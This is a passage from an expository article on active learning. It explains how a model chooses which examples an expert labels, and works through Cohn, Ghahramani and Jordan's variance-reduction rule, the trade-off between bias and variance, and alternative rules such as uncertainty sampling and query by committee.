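# Active learning with statistical models: choosing which examples an expert should label

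## Why it matters which examples an expert labels

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the learning system selects the examples that an expert will label. It belongs to supervised learning, where a program fits a model to examples that come with the right answers and then uses it to predict the answers for new ones. These answers, called labels, may be classes such as "relevant", numbers, or preferences for one text over another. The expert is the person, or sometimes the instrument, that supplies the labels, which takes time or money. Many papers call the expert an "oracle".

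Suppose a lawyer needs to find which of 10,000 documents are relevant to a case, but has time to read only 200. A model trained on her 200 labels will sort the other 9,800, and someone must decide which 200 she reads. The unlabelled documents are the pool, the 200 labels are the label budget, and a request for the label of a chosen document is a query. Random sampling, which chooses the 200 documents at random, is the baseline that other methods have to beat. It needs no model and favours no kind of document, but it can waste much of the lawyer's time. If 2 percent of the documents are relevant, a random 200 will include about four of them, and a model can learn little from four relevant examples.

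An active learning system uses the budget in steps. The lawyer labels a small first batch, often chosen at random. The system trains a model on that batch, scores every remaining document, and sends her the one with the best score. It adds her answer to the training set, retrains the model, and repeats until she has read 200. The formula used to compute the score is called the selection rule. In *Active Learning with Statistical Models* (1996), Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan chose the query they expected to most reduce the variance of the model's predictions, which is how much the predictions would change if the model had learned from a different sample. Other researchers have proposed many other rules.

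The value of saving a label depends on the task. People mark unwanted email as spam for free. By contrast, Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites a report that marking up speech word by word takes ten times as long as the recording, and marking the individual speech sounds takes 400 times as long, or nearly seven hours for one minute of audio. Finding the people, organisations and relations in a simple news story can take half an hour. Marking genes and diseases in biomedical text often requires someone with a doctorate in biology.

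### Learning curves and labels saved

A learning curve plots a model's accuracy or error against the number of labels used to train it. Researchers usually draw one curve for active learning and one for random sampling on the same axes. In an example from Settles, models classify 2,000 posts from internet discussion groups as being about baseball or hockey. After 30 labels, a model trained mainly on the posts it was least certain about classified 81 percent correctly, compared with 73 percent for a model trained on randomly chosen posts.

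That comparison reads the graph vertically, with the number of labels fixed. Reading it horizontally, with the accuracy fixed, shows how many labels active learning saves. Suppose, with invented figures, that random sampling brings the lawyer's model to 85 percent accuracy after 200 labels and active learning does so after 120. The saving at 85 percent is 80 labels, or 40 percent. The same two curves might show no saving at 70 percent accuracy, if both methods get there after 30 labels, so a claim that active learning "halves the labels" means little without the accuracy it refers to.

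Measuring accuracy for these graphs takes a separate set of labelled documents, and published curves seldom include the work of labelling them. The lawyer will also see only one curve, because once she has used her labelling budget on chosen documents, she cannot use it again on random ones. She therefore has no direct way of knowing how much labelling she saved.

A single illustration can also exaggerate the benefit of active learning. Settles shows an artificial data set of 400 points in two classes, on which training with 30 randomly chosen labels gave an accuracy of 0.7 and training with 30 actively chosen labels gave 0.9. The classes overlap so little that a straight line midway between them would classify about 98 percent of the points correctly. An accuracy of 0.7 is therefore an unlucky result for 30 random labels, so the example explains well how the method works but is a poor guide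 to how much it improves accuracy.

### Where the queries come from

The lawyer's system picks from documents that already exist. In one of the earliest settings, the system instead constructs an input from scratch. This works well when any input makes a sensible question. Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan, for example, trained models to predict where the tip of a simulated robot arm would end up, and any pair of joint angles is a usable query for that task. Constructing inputs works less well when a person has to read them. Settles recounts that Baum and Lang used constructed images to train a network to recognise handwriting in the early 1990s, and found that many of the images were unrecognisable hybrids of several characters. Constructed legal documents would probably have a similar problem.

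Constructing examples has worked better where a laboratory supplies the labels. King and colleagues built a "robot scientist" that designed and ran experiments on yeast. The label was whether a mutant strain grew. According to Settles, the robot's choice of experiments cut the cost of materials threefold compared with running the cheapest experiments, and a hundredfold compared with running random ones.

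In the stream setting, real inputs arrive one at a time, and the system either sends each one to the expert or discards it before the next arrives. It usually decides by comparing a score with a threshold. Because every query is a real input, the expert never sees nonsense. The system also needs little memory, which suits small devices. The threshold is hard to set because nobody knows which inputs will arrive later. If it is too low, the system uses up its labeling budget early, on mediocre examples.

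The lawyer is working in the pool setting, where all the candidates are available at once and the system ranks them before it picks. Settles found this setting much more common than the stream in applied papers. It requires more computation, because retraining the model changes the scores of thousands of documents each time.

### Label noise and model uncertainty

A model may give a document a 50 percent chance of being relevant for two different reasons. One is label noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, which no choice of queries can remove. For example, a memo may be so vague that a lawyer who read it afresh on ten different days would call it relevant on five of them. The other is model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. The model may be unsure about a contract in Danish because every document labelled so far is in English. The lawyer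 reads Danish and would give the same answer every time, and a few Danish labels might resolve the model's uncertainty about hundreds of similar contracts.

Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan start from a formula that separates the two. Let y be the label that the expert gives to some input, f the average of the labels she would give to that input if asked many times, and ŷ the model's prediction. The expected squared error of the prediction is then

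E[(ŷ − y)²] = E[(y − f)²] + E[(ŷ − f)²].

The first term on the right is label noise. It doesn't depend on the model or the training data, so queries can reduce only the second term.

Each vague memo is equally likely to be labeled 1 for "relevant" or 0 for "not relevant", so the noise term is 0.25 no matter how many memos the lawyer labels. If the model simply averages the labels of n such memos, the second term is 0.25/n, which is 0.025 after ten labels and 0.0025 after a hundred. The last ninety labels barely improve the model's predictions. Yet the prediction for the next memo is still close to 50 percent, so a rule that looks only for predictions near 50 percent will keep sending the lawyer vague memos instead of the Danish contracts.

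### Origins in statistics and computer science

Statisticians studied how to choose observations decades before machine learning existed. In *On the Standard Deviations of Adjusted and Interpolated Values* (1918), the Danish statistician Kirstine Smith asked how an experimenter should place measurements so that "a limited number of them may give the maximum amount of knowledge". Sharon Lohr's *Kirstine Smith, Statistical Pioneer* (2025) gives the example of deciding how much fertiliser to put on each of a fixed number of fields to learn how yield depends on the dose.

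Smith looked for the design that minimizes the largest standard deviation of the fitted curve over the range of doses. If yield rises in a straight line, half the fields should get the lowest dose and half the highest. Suppose the doses run from −1 to 1, with N fields and a noise variance of σ² in each measurement. With the fields at the two ends, the variance of the fitted line at dose x is σ²(1 + x²)/N, which is at most 2σ²/N. With the fields spread evenly over the range, it is about σ²(1 + 3x²)/N, which reaches 4σ²/N at the ends. The even spread therefore needs twice as many fields to achieve the same maximum variance.

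Smith saw that the better design has a serious weakness, because it leaves no fields in the middle. If yield rises and then falls, the data cannot show it, since a straight line fits two groups of points well. As a compromise, she proposed an even spread with extra clusters at the ends.

Lohr writes that Smith's paper went largely unnoticed for 40 years. The field that later developed is called optimal experimental design. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) credits Kiefer with the field's first modern exposition, in 1959, and lists Fedorov's 1972 book among the full-length treatments. *Neural Network Exploration Using Optimal Experiment Design* (Cohn, 1994) calls Fedorov's account canonical and applies the theory to neural networks.

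Cohn also drew on David MacKay's 1992 paper *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, which framed the problem in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each possible model and revises those probabilities as data come in, so it can value a measurement by the information it expects to gain. MacKay derived three criteria, which differ in what the information should be about. All three assume that the learner is considering the right set of models, and he thought this might be their main weakness. As with Smith's empty middle, a method that chooses data on the assumption that a model is correct may never collect the data that would show it to be wrong.

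A separate line of work began in computer science, with classification. *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling* (Atlas, Cohn and colleagues, 1989) proposed selective sampling, which *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) developed more fully. The method assumes that labels have no noise. If every model that fits the labels so far agrees on an input, that input has only one possible classification. The remaining inputs, on which at least two such models disagree, make up the region of uncertainty. Selective sampling draws unlabelled examples, which are easy to obtain, and asks the expert for a label only when an example falls in that region.

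In the simplest case this amounts to a binary search. Suppose the lawyer's documents are sorted by date and everything after some unknown day is relevant. She can find the boundary among 10,000 documents with 14 queries by always asking about the middle document of those still in doubt. Two hundred random labels would typically leave about a hundred documents undecided.

Neural networks are harder, since nobody can list all the networks that fit the data. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner showed that a simple shortcut, training one network and querying examples where its output lies between a firm yes and a firm no, can miss a whole region of positive examples. In their test, the positive examples lay inside two separate triangles, and in one run the first random sample missed one triangle entirely. The network's output there became a firm no, and after ten rounds of queries no example from that triangle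 had been labeled. Their own method trains two networks on the same labels, one to classify as much as possible as positive and the other as little as possible. The expert then labels examples on which the two networks disagree.

Atlas and colleagues tested the method on a practical problem, predicting whether an electrical power system is safe from overload. Each label requires solving a set of equations, which is slow. They reported an error of 0.56 percent with 3,000 labels, half of them chosen by the method, against 0.86 percent with 3,000 random ones. The 1994 experiments on the same kind of problem gave smaller gains: 5.17 against 5.47 percent with 800 labels, and 4.21 against 4.82 percent with 2,500. According to the paper, the method saves few labels when a model is very flexible, because almost every input stays in the region of uncertainty until the model has already learned the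 task well.

### Labels and computing time

All these methods use extra computation to reduce the number of labels they need. Cohn describes this trade-off as typical of active learning, and it is worthwhile when a measurement means drilling an oil well. Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan estimated that one of their methods could choose a query in about 0.3 seconds on a workstation of the time, while in industry a single data point might take days and cost thousands of dollars.

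Some research on data selection instead starts with a fully labeled data set and looks for a smaller part of it that will train a model as well in less time. This can reduce computing costs, but it saves the expert no work because she has already labeled every example.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof can show that a certain number of labels is enough, or that no selection rule could work with fewer, for every problem that meets its assumptions. But often nobody can check whether the lawyer's documents meet those assumptions until the labelling is done.

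In a simulation, a researcher hides the known labels in a data set and reveals each one when the selection rule picks its example. These labels are free, so the researcher can run active learning and random sampling many times and plot a learning curve for each. But the simulated expert answers every query immediately, at the same price, and with whatever label is in the data set.

Only studies of real annotators can test that last assumption, and it may matter a lot because a selection rule may pick the difficult documents. If a chosen document takes the lawyer twice as long to read as a random one, labeling 40 percent fewer documents takes 20 percent more hours.

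Records from systems in use reflect real budgets and experts, but rarely include a second run with random sampling. Without one, they can show that labeling 200 chosen examples was enough for the job, but not whether 200 random ones would have been enough too. Surveys of practitioners can reveal obstacles that experiments miss, such as difficulty setting up the software. They are weaker evidence of the size of the savings, because a respondent who has used only one method on a project hasn't seen how the other would have performed.

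## Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan's method: ask for the label that most reduces expected variance

A useful query makes the model's later predictions more accurate, but the system has to choose the query before seeing the answer. Cohn and colleagues estimate how much labeling each candidate would reduce the variance of the model's predictions. They average that estimate over the answers the expert might give and the inputs the model is likely to face, then query the candidate with the largest expected reduction.

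### Splitting the error

Apart from label noise, the expected squared error consists of E[(ŷ − f)²], where ŷ is the model's prediction and f is the average label the expert would give. To divide this term further, imagine training the model many times, each time on a different set of labels, and write E[ŷ] for the average of its predictions for one input. Then

E[(ŷ − f)²] = (E[ŷ] − f)² + E[(ŷ − E[ŷ])²].

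The first term on the right is the squared bias, which is the squared error of the average prediction. The second is the variance, which measures how widely the predictions scatter around that average. Suppose f is 10 and three equally likely sets of labels lead to predictions of 11, 12 and 13. The average prediction is 12, so the squared bias is 4 and the variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Their sum, about 4.67, is the average of the three squared errors, 1, 4 and 9.

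An active learning system picks its own inputs, so Cohn and colleagues compute the variance across imagined training sets that have the same inputs but different labels.

Bias is hard to estimate because it depends on f, which is unknown. Variance is easier to estimate because it depends only on how the predictions scatter around their own average. Cohn and colleagues therefore assume that the squared bias is negligible compared with the total error, and choose queries to reduce the variance alone. This would be a bad assumption in the example with predictions of 11, 12 and 13, because removing all of the variance would still leave an error of 4.

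### Scoring a candidate query

For each candidate input, the system uses its current model to predict a distribution over possible labels, with a mean and a variance. It then calculates the variance the model's prediction would have at each of a set of reference points if it added the candidate and its label to the training set, averaging over the possible labels. The reference points are unlabelled inputs drawn from the distribution the model will face. The system averages the variances across these points and asks for the label of the candidate with the lowest average.

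As an example, suppose that in Smith's fertiliser problem yield rises in a straight line with the dose, each measurement has noise variance 1, and a farmer has measured one field at dose 0 and one at dose 1. She can afford to measure one more field. She cares equally about the predictions at doses 0, 1, 2 and 3, so these are the reference points.

If she has measured n fields, and their doses have mean m and variance v, the variance of the fitted line at dose x is

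(σ²/n) × [1 + (x − m)²/v],

where σ² is the noise variance. Here n is 2, m is 0.5 and v is 0.25. At dose 3 the variance is therefore ½ × (1 + 25) = 13, while at doses 0, 1 and 2 it is 1, 1 and 5. The average over the four reference points is 5. The table gives the variances after one more field at dose 1, 2 or 3.

| New field | Variance at 0 | at 1 | at 2 | at 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
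| none | 1 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| dose 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 8.5 | 3.25 |
| dose 2 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 2.33 | 1.08 |
| dose 3 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.61 |

The best query is at dose 3. It constrains the slope of the line so well that it lowers the variance at dose 2 to 0.43, while a field at dose 2 would lower it only to 0.83. A second measurement at dose 1 halves the variance there but reduces it only slightly at the higher doses, where most of the uncertainty is.

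This calculation doesn't use the yield that the farmer will find at dose 3. For a straight line with a known noise variance, the new variance depends only on which doses she measures, so she could plan all her fields in advance. Usually, though, the system must also estimate the noise from the labels. A label far from the line would raise that estimate, and with it the variance of every prediction, so the method needs a predicted distribution for the unknown label.

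The rule is also greedy, meaning it picks the best next query without considering later ones. In his 1994 work on neural networks, Cohn tried planning whole sequences of queries, which takes much more computation, and found no measurable improvement on average.

### Neural networks

The calculation is exact for a straight line but only approximate for a neural network, whose predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in a complicated way. Cohn treated the network's output as if it were a linear function of the weights close to their current values. He also assumed that the noise follows a normal distribution with the same variance everywhere. Under these assumptions, a query at x̃ lowers the variance at a reference point x by

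c(x, x̃)² / (S² + V(x̃)),

where V(x̃) is the current variance of the prediction at the candidate, S² is the estimated label noise, and c(x, x̃) is the covariance of the two predictions, which measures how far they tend to be wrong together. The same formula works for the farmer. The covariance between her predictions at doses 2 and 3 is 8 and the variance at dose 3 is 13, so a field at dose 3 lowers the variance at dose 2 by 8²/(1 + 13), or 4.57, which takes it from 5 to 0.43. A query does little for a reference point if its label is very noisy, or if an error at one input implies nothing about the error at the other.

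To get these covariances, the system has to invert a matrix with one row and one column for every weight. The time this takes grows with the cube of the number of weights, so doubling the weights makes the inversion take about eight times as long. Cohn tried to save time by ignoring most of the matrix, but this produced poor queries. The network also needs retraining after every answer. On one task, choosing 100 examples and training on them took 790 seconds, while training on 100 random examples took 170. His networks had a single hidden layer of 20 units. For a network with a billion weights, the matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody could apply the formula in this form to a large modern model.

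Because of these drawbacks, Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan turned to two other kinds of model, for which they could compute the expected variance quickly and without the linear approximation.

### Mixtures of Gaussians

A mixture of Gaussians describes the data as several overlapping clouds, each with a normal distribution over inputs and labels together. Within each cloud, the best prediction of the label follows a straight line. The model predicts a weighted average of these lines, with more weight on the clouds that are more likely to have produced the input. Expectation-maximisation (EM), an iterative procedure, fits the clouds to the labelled examples.

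After a query, the expected variance of the prediction at a reference point x is

Σᵢ hᵢ² × σᵢ²/(nᵢ + h̃ᵢ) × [1 + (x − mᵢ)²/vᵢ],

where the sum runs over the clouds. Each piece has a counterpart in the farmer's formula:

- hᵢ is the share of responsibility that cloud i has for the reference point, from 0 to 1. Clouds that have nothing to do with x drop out of the sum.
- nᵢ is the number of labelled examples that belong to the cloud. It can be a fraction, because an example may belong partly to several clouds.
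- h̃ᵢ is the cloud's share of responsibility for the query. A query in the middle of a cloud adds nearly one whole example to it, and a distant one adds almost nothing.
- σᵢ² is the expected scatter of labels around the cloud's line once the new label has arrived. The predicted mean and variance of that label enter the calculation here.
- mᵢ and vᵢ are the mean and variance of the cloud's inputs, so the last bracket grows as x moves away from the centre of the cloud.

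With a single cloud, this is the farmer's formula with n + 1 measurements instead of n. With many clouds, the formula favours queries in clouds that have few labels but are responsible for many reference points. If the scatter stays the same, going from two examples to three in a cloud reduces its contribution to the variance by a third, while going from 50 to 51 reduces it by only about 2 percent.

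If the system knows the distribution of the inputs, mᵢ and vᵢ stay fixed. Otherwise it has to estimate them too, and the formula uses the values they would have after the query.

### Locally weighted regression

The other model keeps all the labelled examples and fits a new straight line every time it makes a prediction. In fitting the line for an input x, it gives the example at xⱼ a weight of

hⱼ = exp(−k(x − xⱼ)²).

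This weighting function is the kernel, and the constant k sets its width. With k = 1, an example at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and an example at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. Each prediction depends mainly on nearby examples, so the fitted line can follow a curve.

A narrow kernel leaves few examples to average, which raises the variance. A wide one includes examples so far away that a straight line no longer fits them, which increases the scatter around the line. Cohn and colleagues chose the width with the lowest estimated variance at the reference points. The usual alternative is cross-validation, which picks the width that best predicts labelled examples left out of the fit. It assumes that the labelled examples resemble the inputs the model will face, which may not be true when the system has chosen them.

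The expected variance at x after a query at x̃ again has a closed form, meaning that the system can compute it directly without retraining on imagined labels:

σ²/(n + h̃)² × { Σⱼhⱼ² + h̃² + [(x − m)²/v] × [Σⱼhⱼ²(xⱼ − m)² + h̃²(x̃ − m)²]/v }.

Here n is the sum of the weights of the existing examples, h̃ is the weight of the query, m and v are the weighted mean and variance of the inputs with the query included, and σ² is the expected scatter around the line. If every weight is 1, the expression reduces to the farmer's formula for n + 1 measurements.

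How much a query changes the variance at a reference point depends mostly on the weight h̃. If the query is far from the reference point, h̃ is close to zero and the variance there hardly changes. The best candidate therefore tends to have many reference points and few labeled examples nearby. The sums over existing examples are the same for every candidate, so the system can store most of the calculation and reuse it.

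### The robot arm

Cohn and colleagues tested both models on predicting the tip coordinates of their simulated robot arm from its shoulder and elbow angles. They added 1 percent noise to the angles, so the errors in the coordinates did not follow the normal distribution that both models assume. Results were similar without noise or with noise added to the coordinates.

Each run began with one random example. At every step, the system drew 64 reference points and 64 candidates at random from the full range of angles. For each candidate, it computed the variance expected at each reference point if that candidate were labeled. It then requested the label for the candidate with the lowest average expected variance and retrained.

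With mixtures of 60 Gaussians, active learning's mean squared error, averaged over 10 runs, was consistently about a third of random sampling's. Cohn and colleagues had chosen the number of Gaussians and the length of training that worked best on random examples, so these settings should not have favoured active learning. With locally weighted regression, averaged over 60 runs, active learning had significantly lower variance and error than random sampling. Locally weighted regression also did better on this task than the mixtures or Cohn's earlier neural networks.

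Active learning has a third of the error of random sampling at the same number of labels, but this does not translate directly into labels saved. If the error under random sampling is inversely proportional to the number of labels, random sampling needs three times as many labels to catch up. If the error falls more slowly, the saving is larger.

The estimate of 0.3 seconds per query is for locally weighted regression with 100 labels, at 74 microseconds for each of the 4,096 pairs of candidate and reference point. By the same published timings, the mixture would take about 9 seconds to train and then about 5 seconds to evaluate the pairs.

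The 1994 conference version contains two further checks. In one, Cohn and colleagues trained locally weighted regression on 50 random examples and compared the predicted and actual changes in variance for 100 candidates. Most candidates helped very little, and the predictions identified the few that helped most. In the other, they compared the variance rule with simpler ones, such as querying where the model had the fewest examples or where its output was most sensitive to new data. Over 15 runs, the variance rule had clearly lower median variance and error than all of them. Comparing it with these rules is a harder test than comparing it with random sampling, which any method that spreads its queries sensibly might beat.

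Cohn's 1994 experiments with neural networks suggest that the rule's benefit depends on how freely the arm can move. When the system could ask for any pair of angles, the rule gave almost the same variance as a uniform grid of examples, and only slightly lower variance than random sampling. A grid needs no model, but someone must choose its size in advance.

The advantage was much larger when each new position had to be within 36 degrees of the previous one at the shoulder and 18 degrees at the elbow. Random movements then tend to revisit the same positions. Cohn estimated that matching 100 chosen examples would take about 3,380 random ones. This estimate is rough, because he extended a fitted curve far beyond the 100 examples he had plotted. The best path he planned by hand did slightly better than the rule, but finding it took hours of repeated simulations.

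On a harder version of the task, where the system had to learn how the arm responds to forces, the benefit appeared only after a number of examples. Cohn attributed the delay to the rule's use of the current model to estimate the variance, which an early model does badly. He suggested starting with random examples and switching to the rule once the model is accurate enough, but he had no way to tell when that is.

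### When bias is not negligible

When the arm could move anywhere, the networks also had a problem with bias. Their error at first fell as fast as it did with the uniform grid, but then levelled off at about twice the lowest error that Cohn expected them to reach. The variance was as low as the grid's, so he attributed the remaining error to bias. A network can make wrong predictions with low variance in some region. The rule then avoids that region, because the expected reduction in variance from a label there is small.

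The farmer could have the same problem. Suppose the true yield at doses 1 and 2 is 0.2 higher than a straight line between the ends would suggest. If she chooses among doses 0, 1, 2 and 3, the rule's first four choices will be 3, 3, 0 and 3. With n fields split between the two ends, the average variance is 1.56/n. The fitted line misses the extra yield in the middle, so the average squared bias is 0.02 however many fields she measures. Spreading the fields evenly over the four doses gives a higher variance, 2/n, but a squared bias of only 0.01.

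With 20 fields, the ends give a total error of 0.098, compared with 0.110 for the even spread. The two designs have equal error at about 44 fields. With 400, the ends give 0.024 and the even spread gives 0.015. A bias that is harmless with few labels can therefore dominate the error when there are many, and the rule does not account for this because its score includes only the variance.

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, had already studied this problem for an experimenter who fits a straight line to a quadratic curve. They pointed out that minimising the variance alone leads to measurements spread as widely as possible, even outside the range of interest. Similarly, giving the farmer's next field dose 7 would cut her average variance to 0.42, compared with 0.61 at dose 3, although she has no interest in such a high dose and no reason to think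 a straight line still fits there.

Box and Draper took the range of interest to run from −1 to 1 and measured the spread of a design by the root mean square distance of its points from the centre. If bias is the only source of error, the best spread is 0.58. If bias and variance contribute equally, it is 0.62, and even when variance contributes four times as much as bias, it is only 0.72. Placing half of the measurements at each end gives a spread of 1. They concluded that an experimenter who has to ignore one of the two might do better to ignore the variance. Their calculation covers only polynomials of low degree, but for those it contradicts Cohn and colleagues' choice to ignore the bias.

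Cohn and colleagues recognised the problem and called reducing bias the most important direction for future work. By the time their paper appeared in 1996, Cohn (1995), in *Minimizing Statistical Bias with Queries*, had already tried the opposite simplification, which ignores variance and chooses queries to reduce the squared bias. Let b be the model's bias at a reference point and d the change in its prediction there after a query. The new squared bias is

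(b + d)² = b² + 2bd + d².

Since b² is the same for every candidate, the rule selects the query with the lowest average value of 2bd + d² over the reference points. If the model's prediction is too high by 3, a query that lowers the prediction by 2 reduces the squared bias from 9 to 1, while one that lowers it by 7 overshoots and raises the squared bias to 16.

To work out d, the system guesses the candidate's label by subtracting the estimated bias from its own prediction. It therefore needs to estimate the bias at inputs that have no labels. Cohn's best estimate came from leaving labelled examples out of the fit, recording the model's errors on them, and training a second locally weighted regression to predict such errors elsewhere. With 100 random examples of the robot arm, these estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual bias at 64 reference points. A method based on resampling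 the model's errors reached 0.85, while comparing the straight-line fit with a quadratic one gave poor results. The estimates could be less accurate when the system uses the rule to choose the examples instead of picking them at random.

With free movement, the bias rule had a third of the error of random sampling, only slightly better than the variance rule. When the arm had to move in small steps, both rules had at most a tenth of the error of random sampling, and the bias rule had much less error than the variance rule. The examples included 1 percent noise, so the result did not depend on perfect labels. In the conference version of the paper, Cohn also tested a shortcut, choosing queries by variance and subtracting the estimated bias from the predictions, but it did no better than the variance rule alone.

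An earlier bias rule did worse than the variance rule in the 1994 comparison, so the benefit probably depends on how well the system can estimate the bias. Cohn's later results also come from one kind of model on one simulated arm. They show that the variance rule can miss a large part of the available improvement, but not that bias is the better target in general. He left a rule for reducing bias and variance together to later work.

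An experiment by Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) supports the concern about wrong models. In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, they point out that an active learning system relies on its model both to choose the data and to learn from them. They fitted a straight line to noisy data from the curve 1 + 2x − 0.5x², choosing queries by expected information gain rather than expected variance. Adding a penalty for queries that made the training inputs less like the test inputs gave a lower error than information gain alone or random sampling.

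Resemblance to the test inputs only partly explained why one method had the lowest error. That method also favoured inputs where errors from limited data were likely to offset the model's bias. In two other tasks, locating the source of a signal and modelling drug levels in the body, Tang and colleagues found that it chose the least representative inputs of any method and still had the lowest error.

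### Choosing the reference points

The reference points keep the method from choosing unusual inputs whose labels would barely lower the average variance. Suppose a model predicts a relevance score for each of a lawyer's contracts by averaging the labels of contracts in the same language, with a noise variance of 1. There are 990 Danish contracts, two of them labeled, and 10 Finnish ones, one of them labeled. The variance is 0.5 for the Danish contracts and 1 for the Finnish ones, so a rule that picks the largest variance would choose a Finnish contract. That label would halve the variance for 1 percent of the contracts, which lowers the average over all contracts by 0.005. Another Danish label would lower the variance from 0.5 to 0.33 for 99 percent of them, which lowers the average by 0.165, or 33 times as much.

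The example also shows why the reference points have to come from the distribution of inputs the model will be used on. If half of them were Finnish, the Finnish query would seem to reduce the average by 0.25 and the Danish one by only 0.08. Cohn and colleagues assume that this distribution is known. This is reasonable for a robot arm, whose designers know the range of movement they care about, and for a lawyer who only needs to sort the documents in her pool. It is less reasonable when the model will later sort documents from another company or another year.

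Choosing queries can distort the model's estimate of the input distribution, because a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the chosen examples reflects where the queries were. Cohn and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting the examples to match the reference points, which took about half of the training time. They then found that models without the correction did about as well. They tested this on only a few simple problems, so it is weak evidence that the correction is unnecessary elsewhere.

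Later researchers have used the rule under the name "active learning Cohn", or ALC, often with Gaussian processes, which are models that assume similar outputs for nearby inputs and give a variance with every prediction. *Active Learning for Deep Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2020) traces the name to Cohn's neural-network paper and to later work by Seo and colleagues in 2000. The rule can be used to choose which runs of a slow computer simulation to perform, as in *Deep Intrinsic Coregionalization Multi-Output Gaussian Process Surrogate with Active Learning* (2025), where the simulator provides the labels in place of an expert.

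The tutorial *Gaussian Process Regression for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares ALC with choosing the input that has the largest variance. It finds that ALC gives better designs because it accounts for the effect on the whole range of inputs, but requires more computation because it needs a new variance calculation for every candidate. *Bayesian Transfer Operators in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) similarly notes that the largest-variance rule tends to select isolated outliers.

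In this work the reference points often cover the input space evenly, which suits a simulator when every setting is equally interesting. It would not suit the lawyer, because most combinations of words are not documents anybody would write. Her pool of documents is a much better source of reference points.

### From two inputs to many

The robot arm has only two inputs, so candidates and reference points can easily cover the input space. 64 points are about as dense as an 8-by-8 grid, but the same density with ten inputs would take 8¹⁰ points, or about a billion. Cohn and colleagues suggest replacing the random candidates with a search that starts at one point and moves step by step towards a lower expected variance. This helps where the system can construct its own inputs, but not where it must choose from a pool. Even with this search, locally weighted regression needs labelled examples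 near every prediction, and these become scarce as the number of inputs grows.

The experiments also covered only numerical labels, whereas the lawyer's labels are classes. For classification, Cohn and colleagues suggest replacing the straight lines with logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a class, but they did not test this. If a document has probability p of being relevant, the noise variance of its label is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and 0.09 at 10 percent. The noise therefore varies between documents and depends on the probability that the model estimates, so the closed forms for numerical labels no longer apply exactly.

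## Other rules for choosing queries and what each one measures

Cohn and colleagues' rule needs a formula for the variance of the model's predictions after the next label. Roy and McCallum (2001) point out in *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction* that such a formula is hard to find for a model that classifies text. Many other rules score something easier to compute, such as how unsure the model is about a candidate or how much several models disagree about it. These scores can lead to different queries even in a very simple problem.

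### A two-group example

Suppose every case belongs to one of two groups, and a model predicts a case's label by averaging the labels it has for that case's group. Group A contains 95 percent of the cases and has four labels. Group B contains 5 percent and has one. If the noise variance is 1, a prediction based on n labels has variance 1/n, which is 0.25 for A and 1 for B, so the model is four times as uncertain about B.

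Another label in A would lower the variance there from 0.25 to 0.2. A contains 95 percent of cases, so the average variance would fall by 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Another label in B would lower the variance there from 1 to 0.5, but B contains only 5 percent of cases, so the average would fall by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Cohn and colleagues' rule would choose A because a label there lowers the average variance almost twice as much.

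The calculation treats errors in the two groups as equally serious. If B were patients with a rare condition, and errors about them were ten times as serious, the figure for B would be 0.25 and the best query would be in B. The choice switches to B once errors there are more than 1.9 times as serious as errors in A. The data don't contain this ratio, so whoever runs the system has to supply it.

### Uncertainty about a single label

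The simplest alternative is uncertainty sampling. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994) trained models to recognise news headlines of a given category. At each step they queried the headlines whose estimated probability of belonging to the category was closest to 0.5.

With more than two classes, there are several ways to measure how unsure a model is. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, describe these:

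- Confidence sampling picks the case whose most likely class has the lowest probability.
- Margin sampling picks the case with the smallest gap between the probabilities of its two most likely classes.
- Entropy sampling picks the case with the largest entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the classes. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely. For a yes-or-no label, with logarithms to base 2, it is 1 bit at 50 percent and 0.29 bits at 5 percent.

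Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for one document, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for another. Margin sampling chooses the first document because its top two probabilities are tied, while confidence and entropy sampling choose the second.

All of these rules take little compute, since they need only one trained model and one prediction per case. Lewis and Gale thought the hardest requirement might be getting a sensible measure of certainty from a model with very few labels. The rule also needs a starting point. Their rarest category covered about one headline in 1,500, so a random search could have taken a long time to find an example. They began each run with three headlines from the category.

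Lewis and Gale compared uncertainty sampling with relevance sampling, which queries the documents most likely to be relevant. Relevance sampling suits a lawyer who cares more about finding relevant documents than about training a good model. But Lewis and Gale noted that it works less well as the model improves and tends to select redundant examples.

Uncertainty sampling can waste labels on noise, as with the lawyer's vague memos. Roy and McCallum say it often fails by selecting outliers, whose labels do little to improve predictions for most cases. Lewis and Gale recognised that a single model underestimates the true uncertainty, as did the network that missed one of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's two triangles.

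### Disagreement between models

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, used several models instead of one. They assumed that labels have no noise and considered the version space, which is the set of all models that fit every label so far. A new input divides this set into models that classify it as positive and models that classify it as negative. If the positive share is q, the expected information from the label is

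−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits.

A yes-or-no label is expected to provide 1 bit of information, the maximum possible, when half the models predict each answer, and 0.47 bits when 90 percent of them agree.

For most kinds of model, nobody can calculate q. Seung and colleagues therefore drew an even number of models at random from the version space and queried an input that half of this committee classified as positive and half as negative. Such inputs become rare as the models improve. If a committee of two disagrees on one input in 1,000, the system has to examine about 1,000 inputs to find its next query.

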